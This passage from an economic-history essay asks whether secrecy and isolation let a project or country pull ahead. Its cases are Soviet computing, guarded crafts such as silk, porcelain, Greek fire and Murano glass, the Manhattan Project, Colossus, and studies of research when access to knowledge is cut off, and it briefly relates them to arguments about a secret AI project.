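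Even the CIA's figures show how much the inflow of ideas helped Soviet industry. By those figures, it was three to five years behind after two decades. If density doubles every two years, its chips were 18 to 35 percent as dense as everyone else's. By the earlier calculation, a fully isolated unit with a tenth of the world's chip researchers would make chips only 5 percent as dense after ten years.

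### Isolation, planning and missing customers

Soviet organizations used their computers badly, and better access to American technology would not have fixed this. Planners judged a factory mainly by how many processors it made, so managers neglected printers, storage devices and repairs. Replacing a faulty part could take a year. Goodman quotes a Soviet report about an agricultural institute in Uzbekistan that ran an expensive Ryad computer for three hours a day instead of the required fifteen. The room had no air conditioning and the machine overheated. A computer at one of the institute's branches had stood idle for years.

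A comparison within the communist bloc suggests that isolation mattered. East Germany and Hungary also had planned economies, but their engineers had more contact with the West. Goodman thinks that some of these countries may have had greater computing ability per person than the Soviet Union, and that this contact was one of the most important reasons. CoCom was responsible for only part of the Soviet Union's isolation, because the country also restricted its own engineers' travel and made poor use of the Western sources open to it.

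The lack of civilian customers did at least as much harm as isolation. American manufacturers told the CIA that making chips in huge numbers had helped them find which production steps caused the most defects. Military buyers accounted for only about 7 percent of the value of chips used in the West. The two causes overlap, because a country that can't sell abroad has to find all its customers at home.

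Japan copied the same American computers with very different results. Goodman writes that Japanese companies were the most successful makers of IBM-compatible machines. Customers could switch to these machines easily because they ran IBM's programs, but the companies had to win those customers by offering something better or cheaper. Japan's chipmakers did even better. American companies dominated the chip market in the early 1970s, but by the CIA's 1986 conference Japan had 42 percent of sales outside the communist world, compared with 39 percent for the United States.

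So copying need not leave a country permanently behind. Japanese companies could license American inventions, buy American equipment and sell to American customers. Sony, for example, licensed the transistor from Western Electric in the 1950s and exported radios to the United States. But Japan also had competing private companies with ready access to capital, so comparing it with the Soviet Union can't separate the effects of isolation from those of planning. The East German and Hungarian evidence suggests that contact helped even under planning, but the idle computers suggest that it would not have been enough on its own.

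### Why space and nuclear weapons were different

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, launched the first satellite in 1957 and sent the first person into space in 1961. These projects had one powerful customer, which could take the best engineers and materials from the rest of the economy and reject bad work. They also needed few finished products. A missile designer can use expensive, unreliable chips by testing many and keeping the good ones, or by adding spares. Soviet long-range missiles carried three computers, while American ones carried one. Individual computers failed in test flights, but the CIA knew of no flight that failed because of them.

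A nuclear weapon also remains useful when another country builds a better one, but an office computer that costs ten times as much as a foreign one is a poor product even if it works. Unlike bombs, computers need thousands of separate organizations to learn how to use them, write programs for them and keep them running. Goodman suggests that high-priority Soviet projects succeeded partly because they stood outside the ordinary economy.

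That protection weakened as weapons and spacecraft came to depend on computing. Goodman thinks a shortage of computers was one reason the American space program overtook the Soviet one. By 1985 Soviet scientists were complaining that the lack of a supercomputer was holding back research in physics and chemistry. The CIA believed the same shortage had canceled, delayed or weakened military systems needing very fast computers, and expected missile defense to be among the worst affected.

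## Silk, porcelain, Greek fire and Venetian glass as guarded technologies

Silk, porcelain, Greek fire and Venetian glass are the usual examples of secrets that served their holders for centuries. Romans bought Chinese silk without knowing how it was made, and Pliny the Elder, writing in the first century, thought that people combed it from the leaves of trees. None of the holders was autarkic. China sold silk and porcelain abroad and Venice sold glass, while both tried to keep the methods at home, an early form of selective secrecy. Greek fire was a weapon, and the Byzantines did not sell it. Chinese governments restricted exports at times, and the Ming dynasty banned private overseas trade for most of the period from 1371 to 1567, but these restrictions had little to do with protecting craft secrets.

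### Chinese silk

According to legend, the empress Leizu discovered silk when a cocoon fell into her tea and began to unwind. Archaeologists have found that people in China were working with silk by the third millennium BC. The valuable knowledge was how to breed a domesticated moth, feed its caterpillars on mulberry leaves and kill the pupa before it broke out of the cocoon, which could then be unwound as a single thread hundreds of meters long. Weavers elsewhere, including on the Greek island of Kos, used silk from wild moths, usually from broken cocoons, which gave shorter fibers and coarser cloth.

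Popular histories say that China put to death anyone who took silkworms abroad. If it did, the threat failed fairly early. A Chinese chronicle of the third century AD describes the Japanese as raising silkworms, and Korea probably learned the craft before Japan. Khotan, an oasis kingdom on the trade route west, also produced silk. A seventh-century pilgrim heard the legend there that a Chinese princess had brought silkworm eggs to the kingdom in her headdress.

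Silk production reached the Mediterranean later. Pliny complained that India, China and Arabia together took at least 100 million sesterces a year from the Roman Empire for goods that included silk, spices and pearls. China received only part of what Romans paid for silk, because merchants along the way, above all in Persia, added their own profits. According to the historian Procopius, the emperor Justinian was looking for a way to avoid buying silk through Persia when, in about 552, some monks offered to bring him silkworm eggs. Another Byzantine writer says a Persian brought the eggs in a hollow cane. The Byzantine Empire then began to produce its own silk, though it continued to import silk for a long time.

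After silkworm eggs reached the Mediterranean, the craft spread mainly with the people who practiced it, and Byzantium lost its advantage in turn. In 1147 the fleet of Roger II of Sicily carried off silk workers from Thebes and Corinth, and Roger settled them in Palermo. Venice's silk industry expanded after 1314, when craftsmen fled there from political turmoil in Lucca, then the leading silk town in Europe.

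### Chinese porcelain

Chinese potters were making porcelain by about the seventh century. They mixed kaolin, a white clay, with a crushed rock and fired it at around 1,300 degrees Celsius until it became hard, white and translucent. A foreign potter could study a finished bowl for years without learning how it was made. The economic historian Stephan Epstein notes in *Transferring Technical Knowledge and Innovating in Europe, c.1200-1800* (Epstein 2005) that the product of a chemical process seldom reveals the method, whereas a craftsman can take a clock apart to see how it was built. But people could tell from the bowl that porcelain was possible, which encouraged them to keep trying to make it.

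China kept its lead in porcelain through distance, good clay and a large trained workforce at least as much as through secrecy. The Jesuit François-Xavier d'Entrecolles described the whole process in letters of 1712 and 1722 from Jingdezhen, the main porcelain town, where some of his converts worked in the industry. Korea had made porcelain for centuries by then. Japan began in the early 1600s with the help of potters its armies had captured in Korea. When civil war disrupted Chinese exports in the middle of the century, Dutch merchants bought Japanese porcelain instead. Potters in the Middle East, and later in Delft, had imitated porcelain without knowing the secret by covering ordinary earthenware with an opaque white glaze.

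Europe's first hard porcelain came from Saxony. Its ruler, Augustus the Strong, had detained Johann Friedrich Böttger, a young alchemist who claimed he could make gold. In 1708 Böttger and the scientist Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus made porcelain instead, and two years later Augustus opened a factory in the castle at Meissen. The factory divided the recipe so that different people knew the clay mixture and the glaze. Within a decade, workers from Meissen had taken the process to Vienna.

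China had no European competitor in porcelain for about a thousand years, whereas Meissen got one in less than ten. Saxony guarded its process more strictly than China had, but nearby states were willing to pay for its workers. Chinese sales to Europe nevertheless kept growing for decades after Meissen opened. Salvagers recovered about 150,000 pieces of porcelain from the *Geldermalsen*, a Dutch ship that sank on its way home in 1752. Jingdezhen could make good porcelain cheaply and in huge quantities, so much of what China earned from it did not depend on the secret.

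### Greek fire

Greek fire was a burning liquid that Byzantine ships sprayed at their enemies through metal tubes. Cartwright, in *Greek Fire*, dates its first use to 678, when an Arab fleet was threatening Constantinople. Kallinikos, a refugee from Syria, is traditionally credited with inventing it. Historians once suspected that it was an early gunpowder or a mixture containing quicklime, but according to *‘Greek fire’ revisited* (Haldon, 2006), they now widely agree that it was based on petroleum.

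In the tenth century the emperor Constantine VII warned his son never to share Greek fire. According to the passage HistoryNet quotes, anyone who gave it to another nation should lose his office, be cursed by the Church and suffer a cruel death. The son was to tell foreigners who asked for it that an angel had revealed the secret to Constantine the Great, who had died more than three centuries before anyone recorded the weapon's use.

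Some popular accounts, such as *The Liquid Flame That Water Could Not Kill*, say that the Byzantine Empire divided up the knowledge of Greek fire so that few people understood the whole system. No Byzantine text describes this, but some indirect evidence supports it. In 812 the Bulgarians captured 36 of the tubes and a supply of the liquid, and there is no record that they used them. Fuel and equipment were apparently not enough without a crew who knew how to heat the liquid, pressurize it and aim it.

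The Byzantine princess Anna Komnene describes attacks with Greek fire on a Pisan fleet in 1099 and on the Normans in 1108, among the last on record, according to Southern Cross University. Medievalware notes that the weapon is missing from accounts of how Constantinople resisted the Fourth Crusade, which captured the city in 1204. Sky History suggests that the knowledge died with the last people who understood it. Secrecy could explain that, but the empire had also let its navy decay and lost contact with the oil-bearing coasts of the Black Sea. When Haldon tried to recreate the weapon in 2002, he needed a special kind of crude oil. The craft may have died out because nobody could practice it any more.

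Greek fire earned no money, but it helped save Constantinople at least twice, which was worth more to the Byzantine Empire than any export. The lead it gave the empire did not grow, however. Arab forces had their own petroleum weapons by the ninth century, and the empire was considerably smaller in 1200 than in 678.

### Murano's glass

Venice ordered its glassmakers to move their furnaces to the island of Murano in 1291. The order was meant to protect the city from fire, as the historian Francesca Trivellato explains in a chapter of *Guilds, Innovation, and the European Economy, 1400-1800* (Epstein and Prak 2008). Many accounts instead describe it as a way to guard the glassmakers' methods, and The Courtauld's *From Venice to London* says the republic confined its craftsmen there.

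In the first half of the fifteenth century, Murano's glassmakers developed their famous secret, a crystal glass clearer than any before it. They purified the ash of seashore plants and melted it with ground pebbles, up to 98 percent silica, from two Italian rivers. The best ash came from Syria and Egypt, so even this secret recipe depended on imports.

Inside Murano, the recipe for crystal was hardly a secret. All the furnaces stood along one street, and within a few decades most producers knew how to make it. They still competed over refinements, which families wrote down in recipe books. These books were valuable enough to form part of a bride's dowry, and rivals sometimes stole them.

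Venice used the law to guard its glassmaking secrets against outsiders. *Glass expert digs into secrets of historic Venetian process* (Carola 2016) repeats the story that anyone who revealed them faced death. The punishments were severe, but Trivellato finds that they often failed. The Courtauld reports that glassmakers from Murano had opened workshops in Antwerp by the sixteenth century, and that many could not go home for fear of punishment. Historians still debate how secretive the industry was, and *Shaping Identity through Glass in Renaissance Venice* (Scuro 2021) stresses how many craftsmen moved in and out.

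In 1665 and 1666 Louis XIV's minister Jean-Baptiste Colbert lured some Venetian glassmakers to Paris to make mirrors. This gave France the Venetian method, but a new method that the French patented in 1688 hurt Venice more. Venetians blew a cylinder of glass and stretched it flat by hand. The French poured molten glass onto a large surface and polished it, which took half the time, produced much bigger mirrors and needed fewer skilled workers.

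English and Bohemian glassmakers meanwhile developed their own alternatives to Venetian crystal. An English patent of 1676 covered a crystal made with lead, and in the same year Johann Kunckel made one with potash in Bohemia. Both could match Venetian crystal in quality, and their ingredients cost much less. The inventors had some help from emigrant Venetian craftsmen and from a glassmaking manual that the Florentine priest Antonio Neri had published in 1612. But they did not need Murano's exact recipe, which was worth much less from then on, even to those who had kept it secret.

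After leading the world in crystal for about two centuries, Murano's glassmakers began copying their rivals. They adopted cheaper sand and a potash crystal of their own, and moved into small mirrors and glass beads. They never matched the large mirrors that the French made by casting. Casting required far more capital, and Venice did not adopt it until the middle of the nineteenth century.

### Whether the secrets paid

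China and Venice guarded valuable methods for hundreds of years and lost few sales by doing so, because a customer could enjoy a silk robe or a crystal goblet without learning how to make one. This suggests that secrecy can be profitable. It does not contradict Christiano's argument that people who hoard their inventions fall behind those who sell them, because that argument concerns projects that decline revenue. These cases therefore give little support to a project that would have to withhold its product as well as its methods.

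China and Venice also had no good alternative to secrecy. Venice passed the first patent law in Europe in 1474, but no authority could enforce a Venetian patent in Paris, so a glassmaker who explained his recipe to a foreigner would soon have had a competitor who paid him nothing. An inventor today can license a patent or rent out access to a program. Secrecy may have been the best choice then, but that doesn't make it the best choice for a modern company.

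People kept these secrets less well than the length of the monopolies suggests. A foreigner who knew how to make silk still needed mulberry trees and years of practice, and one who knew how to make porcelain needed kaolin. Technology also changed slowly. Murano could earn a great deal from one recipe over two centuries because rivals took that long to think of something better. With faster research, an equally good secret would become obsolete sooner.

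We can't infer how often secrecy works from these four cases, because they are famous for how long the secret lasted or for how beautiful or frightening the product was. Workshops whose best ideas leaked after a month are forgotten, and a secret whose only owner died without sharing it would probably leave no record.

### Income without faster growth

A secret technology can make a country richer without raising its growth rate for long. Suppose a guarded product rises from nothing to 5 percent of a country's income over a century and displaces no other work. The country ends up about 5.3 percent richer than it would have been, which adds about 0.05 percentage points a year to its growth. Once sales stop expanding, the product adds nothing more to growth, even if nobody else learns the secret.

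Murano's glass output grew by roughly 0.4 percent a year between 1592 and the 1760s, judging by the ash its furnaces used, which rose from about 572 tons to nearly 1,200 tons a year. Most of that increase had little to do with the crystal secret. In 1780 crystal took only 190 of the 1,670 tons of Sicilian ash that the guild bought, while beads and enamel took 765. Venice sold its beads mainly to European traders, who exchanged them for furs in North America and for gold, ivory and slaves in West Africa. The beads stayed cheap because poorly paid women did much of the work.

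Glass employed about 30 percent of Venice's artisans in 1780, but the city as a whole did not prosper as glassmaking did. The workforce at the Arsenal, its shipyard, fell from more than 6,000 in 1423 to 1,751 in 1780. Trivellato writes that by the time the republic fell in 1797, the city's industries were smaller and less vibrant than in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries. In China, too, income per person was falling while its porcelain sold best in Europe.

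These cases don't show that secrecy slowed these economies down, because wars, new trade routes and population growth mattered far more, and hardly any economy grew quickly before 1800. Yudkowsky's argument concerns a technology whose output is used to improve it, and none of these four worked that way. Knowing how to unwind a cocoon let people make silk, for example, but it didn't help them discover the next technique.

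### Crafts that shared their methods

Other European crafts spread their methods widely, and some advanced a long way. Cathedral builders regularly called in experts from other cities. Epstein measures their progress by the height of the main supporting piers relative to their width. The ratio was 4.4 at Chartres, about twice that at Amiens and Beauvais a generation later, and 13.8 at Palma by around 1350. Every trained mason north of the Alps knew the geometry behind Gothic design, though it was reputed to be the masons' most closely guarded secret. In 1459 masons from across central Europe met at Regensburg and agreed that nobody should have to pay to be taught.

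In *Craft Guilds, Apprenticeship, and Technological Change in Preindustrial Europe*, Epstein argues that craft guilds arose to train apprentices in skills they could use elsewhere, and that inventions spread as those workers migrated. He claims that no innovation of the period spread through print alone, and that a Dutch machine for making paper pulp took over a century to reach France because France lacked mechanics who could build and repair it.

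According to Epstein, technological leadership in Europe moved from Italy to the southern Rhineland and southern Netherlands, then to the Dutch Republic and finally to Britain. Each new leader added immigrants' skills to its own and advanced further. Europe as a whole kept progressing as leadership moved, whereas Epstein describes progress in China and India as bursts separated by long periods of near-stagnation. He speculates that Chinese craftsmen may have moved around less because the most advanced workshops were under imperial control. However, Europe and China differed in too many other ways for the comparison to show much about the effect of craftsmen's mobility.

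Epstein concedes that there are few direct records of craftsmen teaching one another on site, since people wrote things down mainly when there was a dispute. The historian Sheilagh Ogilvie considers guilds harmful on balance because they shut out women, Jews and foreigners, many of whom could have done the work. Sharing was also more common in trades such as shipbuilding and clockmaking, where craftsmen needed one another's parts and skills, than in glassmaking, where a craftsman with a good recipe could profit from it alone.

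Murano's competing workshops shared a street and learned from each other while the state tried to keep foreigners out, much as Renaissance Technologies let its scientists discuss everything inside the company. Venice also welcomed other people's secrets. Between 1474 and 1788 its senate granted 200 patents to foreigners, who often used them to get around the guilds, and in 1612 an English entrepreneur brought the city a machine for knitting silk stockings.

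Until the late seventeenth century, Britain imported the best techniques in metalworking, glass, pottery, watches and textiles from the Continent, along with the people who knew them. By 1720 British industry had caught up enough to have techniques worth protecting, and Parliament banned skilled workers from emigrating.

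## Secret wartime projects and the economies that supplied them

Bans on emigration were hard to enforce, but governments at war have kept some technologies secret more successfully. The best-known case is the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs. Many of its employees learned what they had been working on only when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio. The project hid its purpose and results, but it was never isolated. It drew people, materials and ideas from the world's largest economy and several other countries, so it provides evidence about secrecy but little about autarky.

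### The size of the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project cost about $2.2 billion and employed around 130,000 people at its peak, according to Gosling's official history, *The Manhattan Project* (2010). Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, gives a peak of 125,310 in June 1944, less than two years after the army took over. Turnover was high, and about a fifth of the construction workers at one site quit or lost their jobs each month. Wellerstein therefore estimates that roughly half a million people worked on the bomb before the war ended, or one American in 250.

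In its most expensive year, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of GDP and 1 percent of federal spending, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. The Service gives that year as 1946, but the percentages fit 1944, when the project spent $939 million, more than three times as much as in 1946.

Gosling also repeats a claim that the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, used a seventh of the electricity generated in the United States. Reed, in *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, checked this against the army's official history and national statistics and found that the figure was about 0.9 percent, even in August 1945. Reed suspects that the seventh was a share of the regional supplier's capacity. A project that takes 1 percent of a country's electricity is much easier to supply and to hide than one that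 takes 14 percent.

### What the project took from outside

The project started from public science. James Chadwick identified the neutron in Cambridge in 1932, and in December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that neutrons could split uranium atoms. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr brought the news to New York in January 1939. Vannevar Bush, who organized American war research, blocked further publication on uranium in 1940, but by then physicists in all the major powers knew the basic facts.

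Many of the project's leading scientists were refugees from fascism, including Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and Hans Bethe. Two more refugees, Rudolf Peierls and Otto Frisch, did the theoretical work behind a British report of July 1941. The report concluded that ten kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, would make a bomb, and that one could be ready in about two years. American reviewers had just told Bush twice that they could promise no quick results, but the British report changed his mind. Britain later sent scientists to every Manhattan Project facility.

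Most of the uranium came from the Belgian Congo. In 1940 the head of the mining company Union Minière shipped about 1,200 tons of ore to a warehouse on Staten Island, partly to keep it from the Germans, but at first he could not persuade the American government to buy it. The company eventually supplied about two-thirds of the project's uranium, according to the National Park Service. More came from Canada. According to the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility's *Use of Canadian Uranium*, an American order for 60 tons was enough to reopen a closed mine there in 1942. The only American source was the Colorado Plateau.

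Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* lists "special operating materials", which presumably include the ore, at $103 million, or about 5 percent of spending through 1945. Like the computer chips in the earlier trade example, the ore took up a small share of the budget but would have been very hard to replace.

The project also borrowed 14,700 tons of silver from the United States Treasury to wind its magnets, because copper was scarce. It returned all but 67 tons after the war, according to the Department of Energy's *Our Hidden Past*. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington. Tennessee Eastman and Union Carbide ran the two largest uranium plants at Oak Ridge, with equipment from companies such as General Electric and Westinghouse. These companies brought engineers, suppliers and managers that no new organization could have assembled in three years.

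Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, accounted for only about 4 percent of the Manhattan Project's spending through 1945, and other research for about as much. Nearly three-quarters went to building plants and other start-up costs. Research alone could not have produced a bomb, because in 1940 a single laboratory instrument would have needed 27,000 years to separate one gram of uranium-235.

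The project closed only one of the four flows, the outward flow of ideas. It had nothing to sell, but it didn't need revenue because taxpayers paid for it. Kokotajlo thought a government could keep a secret AI project going the same way. Secrecy even helped by letting General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, spend money without the usual political arguments.

Secrecy also slowed the Manhattan Project. Roosevelt had excluded the navy from it, and Groves lost track of a naval laboratory's work on another method of enriching uranium until the physicist Robert Oppenheimer told him about it in April 1944. Groves then ordered a plant with more than twenty times as many columns as the navy's, to be ready in ninety days. Secrecy was only part of the reason for the delay, because Bush had known about the method since 1942 and thought it too slow.

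### The German and Soviet projects

Germany and the Soviet Union began with the same published physics.

| | United States | Germany | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of full-scale effort | 1942 | Never | August 1945 |
| People | About 500,000 by the end of the war | About 70 scientists in 1942 | About 600,000 |
| Main sources of uranium | Congo, Canada, Colorado | Stocks captured in Belgium, Czech mines | Stocks captured in Germany, then mines in eastern Europe and Central Asia |
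| Help from other countries' secret work | British research and scientists | Almost none | Detailed reports from spies |
| First chain reaction | December 1942 | Never | December 1946 |
| First bomb | July 1945 | Never | August 1949 |

German physicists had a head start and plenty of uranium. But early in 1942 the German army decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and it gave up control of the research. When Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg and his colleagues that June what they needed, they requested so little that Speer lost interest. The effort cost perhaps a thousandth of what the Americans spent. Germany spent so little because the bomb was a low priority, but that priority also reflected limited resources, since a country fighting on several fronts and under heavy bombing could hardly have built another Oak Ridge. Germany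 had also driven out many of its best physicists.

American secrecy may also have hurt Germany. In 1940 Fermi and Szilard found that pure graphite would work in a reactor, and Szilard insisted on not publishing the result. In Heidelberg, Walther Bothe tested graphite that was probably impure and got a discouraging result. The Germans therefore relied on heavy water from a single plant in Norway, which saboteurs and bombers later disabled. However, the historian Mark Walker argues that the German army knew about the impurities and rejected pure graphite because it cost too much. If he is right, publishing the American result would have changed little.

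The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed in 1942 that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. Spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, supplied far more information, and the first Soviet bomb copied the American plutonium design. Even so, the Soviet project stayed small until Hiroshima, after which Stalin gave it almost unlimited priority. Wellerstein points out that the resulting workforce was a similar share of the population to the American one. It was a heavier burden because the Soviet Union was much poorer and the war had wrecked much of its industry.

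The historian David Holloway estimates that spying saved the Soviet project one or two years. But the Soviet Union still took 32 months to get from its first chain reaction to its first bomb, compared with 31 for the United States, even though only the Soviet engineers had a proven design. They still had to find uranium, build reactors and learn to handle plutonium. Similarly, the engineers who copied IBM's computers had to make them from Soviet parts. Resources and priorities therefore explain most of the difference between these projects and Germany's, while stolen information mainly affected how soon the Soviet Union finished.

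### A four-year military lead

The American monopoly on the bomb lasted just over four years. Bush and his colleague James Conant had predicted in 1944 that the American and British lead would last no more than three or four. In 1945, after meeting with executives from DuPont, Union Carbide and other contractors, a government committee concluded that the Soviet Union would need three to ten years to build comparable plants.

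Even close partners struggled to repeat the work alone. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, but Congress stopped nearly all sharing of atomic information in 1946, and Britain did not test a bomb until October 1952.

The atomic bomb gave the United States a military lead, but it gave the country nothing to sell and did not make American factories or laboratories more productive. Nuclear power might have turned this into an economic lead, but the Soviet Union built the first reactor to supply a public electricity grid, in 1954, and Britain opened the first large nuclear power station, in 1956. The United States produced an unusually large share of world output in 1945 because its economy had boomed while the war ruined others, and that share fell as they recovered.

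The monopoly didn't bring political dominance either. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy. This is weak evidence against Kokotajlo's view that a lead of a few years can be decisive, because the United States had few bombs at first and never tried to conquer anyone with them. His argument also concerns a lead in many technologies at once.

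### Colossus and the EDVAC report

Colossus, a British codebreaking machine, shows what can happen to an invention after a secret project ends. Tommy Flowers, a Post Office telephone engineer, built the electronic machine for analysts at Bletchley Park, who needed a fast way to work out the settings of the German high command's cipher machine. Colossus also grew out of civilian technology, because Flowers had learned from telephone equipment that electronic valves were reliable if they were left on. The first machine began work early in 1944, and there were ten by the end of the war. The government then broke up most of them, Flowers burned his drawings on orders, and the public heard almost nothing about Colossus until the 1970s.

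The American army had meanwhile paid for ENIAC, a much larger electronic computer, at the University of Pennsylvania. In June 1945 the mathematician John von Neumann, a consultant to the project, wrote a draft report on its planned successor, EDVAC. The report described a computer that keeps its program in the same memory as its data, so that users can change its task without rewiring it. ENIAC was still secret, but an army officer on the project, Herman Goldstine, sent copies to people in the United States and Britain. ENIAC's chief designers, John Mauchly and Presper Eckert, resented this. They thought von Neumann had received credit for shared ideas, and lawyers later decided that circulating the report had made those ideas impossible to patent. (During the war the government could also order inventors to keep their patent applications secret.)

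Maurice Wilkes of Cambridge borrowed a copy of the "First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC" for one night in 1946, and by 1949 he had a machine based on its ideas running. Alan Turing, who had worked at Bletchley Park, recommended the report to readers of his own computer design. Colossus, the codebreaking machine used at Bletchley, was secret, so it could influence later machines only through people who knew about it but could not say so. Max Newman, who had led the section that used Colossus, started a computer project in Manchester, where engineers ran the first stored program in June 1948.

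Historians disagree about how much the secrecy harmed Britain. Flowers believed that both he and British industry would have done better if the government had revealed Colossus within ten years of the war. Because he couldn't cite his work on it, he struggled to persuade others to back his plans for electronic telephone exchanges. Brian Randell, the computer scientist who uncovered much of the story, instead emphasized how much the project had contributed to British computing through its veterans.

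Any estimate of the loss from secrecy is largely guesswork. Colossus did not store its program, so publishing its design would not have replaced the EDVAC report. Britain was level with the United States or ahead of it around 1950, and the Manchester company Ferranti delivered one of the first commercial computers in 1951. British companies fell behind later, when American companies had a much larger home market and generous military contracts. The secrecy clearly denied Flowers recognition and probably slowed some British engineers by a few years, but there is no good evidence that Britain lost a lead in computing because of it.

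### Projects that stopped at one device

A supporter of Yudkowsky could object that none of these projects tried to compound its gains. The Manhattan Project had what the Congressional Research Service calls "a clear and singular goal", and a finished bomb doesn't help anyone build a better one. So its failure to make the United States outgrow the rest of the world isn't evidence about how a project would do if its product improved itself.

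The objection is correct, but it also means supporters of a runaway AI project can't cite the Manhattan Project as a precedent for sustained growth. The project expanded very quickly because it hired people and bought materials from an economy hundreds of times its size. If it had grown another hundredfold, it would have taken 40 percent of American output, about as much as the entire war effort did at its height. Long before then, it would have run short of workers and become impossible to hide. Only a project that produced most of its own labor and machines could avoid that limit.

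Computers came closer to a technology that compounds, since engineers soon used them to design better ones. After the war, codebreaking agencies had the money and the motive to develop them in secret. The US Navy's codebreakers received an advanced computer called Atlas in 1950, but they had ordered it from a private company, Engineering Research Associates, which was selling a version to other customers by the end of 1951.

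## What happens to research when access to knowledge is opened or cut off

Nobody can say what British engineers would have built if they had been able to read about Colossus. To measure how secrecy harms research, economists therefore look for events that changed access to one piece of knowledge but not to a similar one, and compare the research that followed. In most cases, losing access reduced later research and gaining it led to more, though most of the losses fell on the people who were shut out.

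### Scientists cut off after 1914

When the First World War began, scientists in the Allied countries lost contact with those in Germany and Austria-Hungary. A German chemistry journal that used to reach Harvard's library about 26 days after publication took about 500 days in 1917. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies until 1926 and kept them out of many conferences.

Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, found that the share of citations going to the enemy's recent research fell by about 85 percent, relative to citations of research from home. Scientists kept citing the enemy's prewar work as before, so they were probably unaware of the newer papers rather than unwilling to cite them. Scientists in neutral countries showed no such drop.

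Some fields depended on enemy research much more than others. Before World War I, 32 percent of American biochemists' citations to leading research went to work from future enemy countries, mainly Germany, compared with 6 percent for American biologists. Estimates based on 8,734 scientists in many countries imply that the biochemists' yearly output of papers fell 33 percent relative to the biologists' after 1914. Italian physicists, who relied even more on enemy research, published 55 percent fewer papers than they would have if they had relied only on leading research from Italy.

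Access to the very best research mattered most. Scientists who had relied on the most-cited 1 percent of the other side's papers lost about twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3 percent. The drop in papers published was also far larger among the most productive scientists than among their colleagues. By 1930, four years after the boycott ended, the fields that had relied on enemy research still hadn't caught up.

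The war disrupted research in other ways, but comparing fields within the same group of countries removes much of this effect. The results also hold without the chemists, many of whom worked on weapons. The estimates may be too low, because they leave out any harm that affected every field equally. They also can't separate the effect of losing journals from the effect of losing conversations, since the scientists lost both at once.

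### Patents kept secret in the Second World War

During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, about one in 25. In the peak year, the orders covered more than half of all radar applications. An inventor who received an order could offer the invention to the government, but got no patent and risked prison for describing it to anyone else. The office lifted nearly all the orders on November 30, 1945, so secrecy could last years for an invention from 1941 but only a few months for one from 1945.

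Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this difference to estimate how secrecy affected later inventions. He compared secret patents with open ones of the same type and year, and checked whether those kept secret longer were cited less. Among inventors without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940, after accounting for the difference between the same years among open patents. The gap appeared mainly in citations from inventions of the next few years and then faded. Other inventors had apparently missed a few years of follow-up work, but they did not overlook the secret inventions permanently.

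Gross found no such effect for companies doing research for the war effort. They could ask permission to share a secret invention with military suppliers and other trusted partners, which may have been enough to keep the work going.

The orders also hurt some of the companies that received them. Those with a large share of their applications under secrecy were less likely to patent in the same field after the war, and the difference lasted until at least 1960. The effect was strongest among small companies and those without a government customer. Some may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks most did less research, because large companies could have relied on trade secrets more easily than small ones, yet they changed their behavior less.

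Gross also searched the catalogs of Du Pont, the largest American chemical maker, for new chemical terms from patent titles. About 10 percent of the terms from patents that officials had never reviewed for secrecy appeared there, but almost none of the terms from secret patents did in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 the difference had disappeared.

Gross could not establish how much the secrecy orders slowed American invention overall. The fields with the most orders were growing quickly before the war and kept growing quickly afterward. Inventors who couldn't build on a secret radar design may have worked on something else nearly as useful.

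### Tensions between the United States and China

Since about 2016, the United States and China have become much more suspicious of each other's scientists. In 2018 the US Department of Justice began the China Initiative, which investigated researchers suspected of passing technology to China. It brought 77 cases before closing in 2022. The National Institutes of Health, the largest public funder of American medical research, separately investigated scientists with ties to China.

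*The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines the publications of more than 113,000 scientists. Those who had worked with colleagues in China became less productive than those who had worked with colleagues in other foreign countries, especially when papers were weighted by citations. In interviews, scientists told the researchers they had become reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese partners, according to *What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?*, a summary by SCCEI, a Stanford research center. They feared losing talented people and access to laboratories and equipment.

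Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, compared changes on both sides after 2016, inferring researchers' ethnicity from their names. Ethnically Chinese students became 15 percent less likely to enter American doctoral programs, and those who did enter were 4 percent less likely to stay in the country afterward. Ethnically Chinese researchers already in the United States became 8 to 11 percent less productive, including many who were unlikely to be investigated. Flynn and colleagues attribute most of this to fear and perceived hostility rather than to formal rules.

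Researchers in China cited recent American work less, but those who had relied on it published about as much as before. This differs from what happened after 1914, when Harvard's chemists had to wait over a year for a German journal. Chinese researchers could still read most American papers online. China's own research was also improving quickly, so its scientists had more good work at home to cite. The result therefore doesn't show that a country can do without foreign ideas. The clearest loss in this case came from people leaving, staying away or working in fear.

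### What happened when access became easier

Reading about a discovery may not be enough to let researchers use it. A biologist who wants to repeat an experiment on a new line of cells, for example, needs the cells. Biological resource centers store such materials and send them to any qualified researcher. The economist Scott Stern told MIT News that sharing materials makes the next round of research cheaper and its results more precise.

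Stern and Jeffrey Furman tested this in *Climbing Atop the Shoulders of Giants* (2011). Scientists usually deposit their most promising materials in the centers, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the benefit. Furman and Stern instead studied materials that moved to a center for unrelated reasons, such as a researcher changing jobs. After the move, citations to the original papers rose by more than half relative to citations to similar papers whose materials had not moved.

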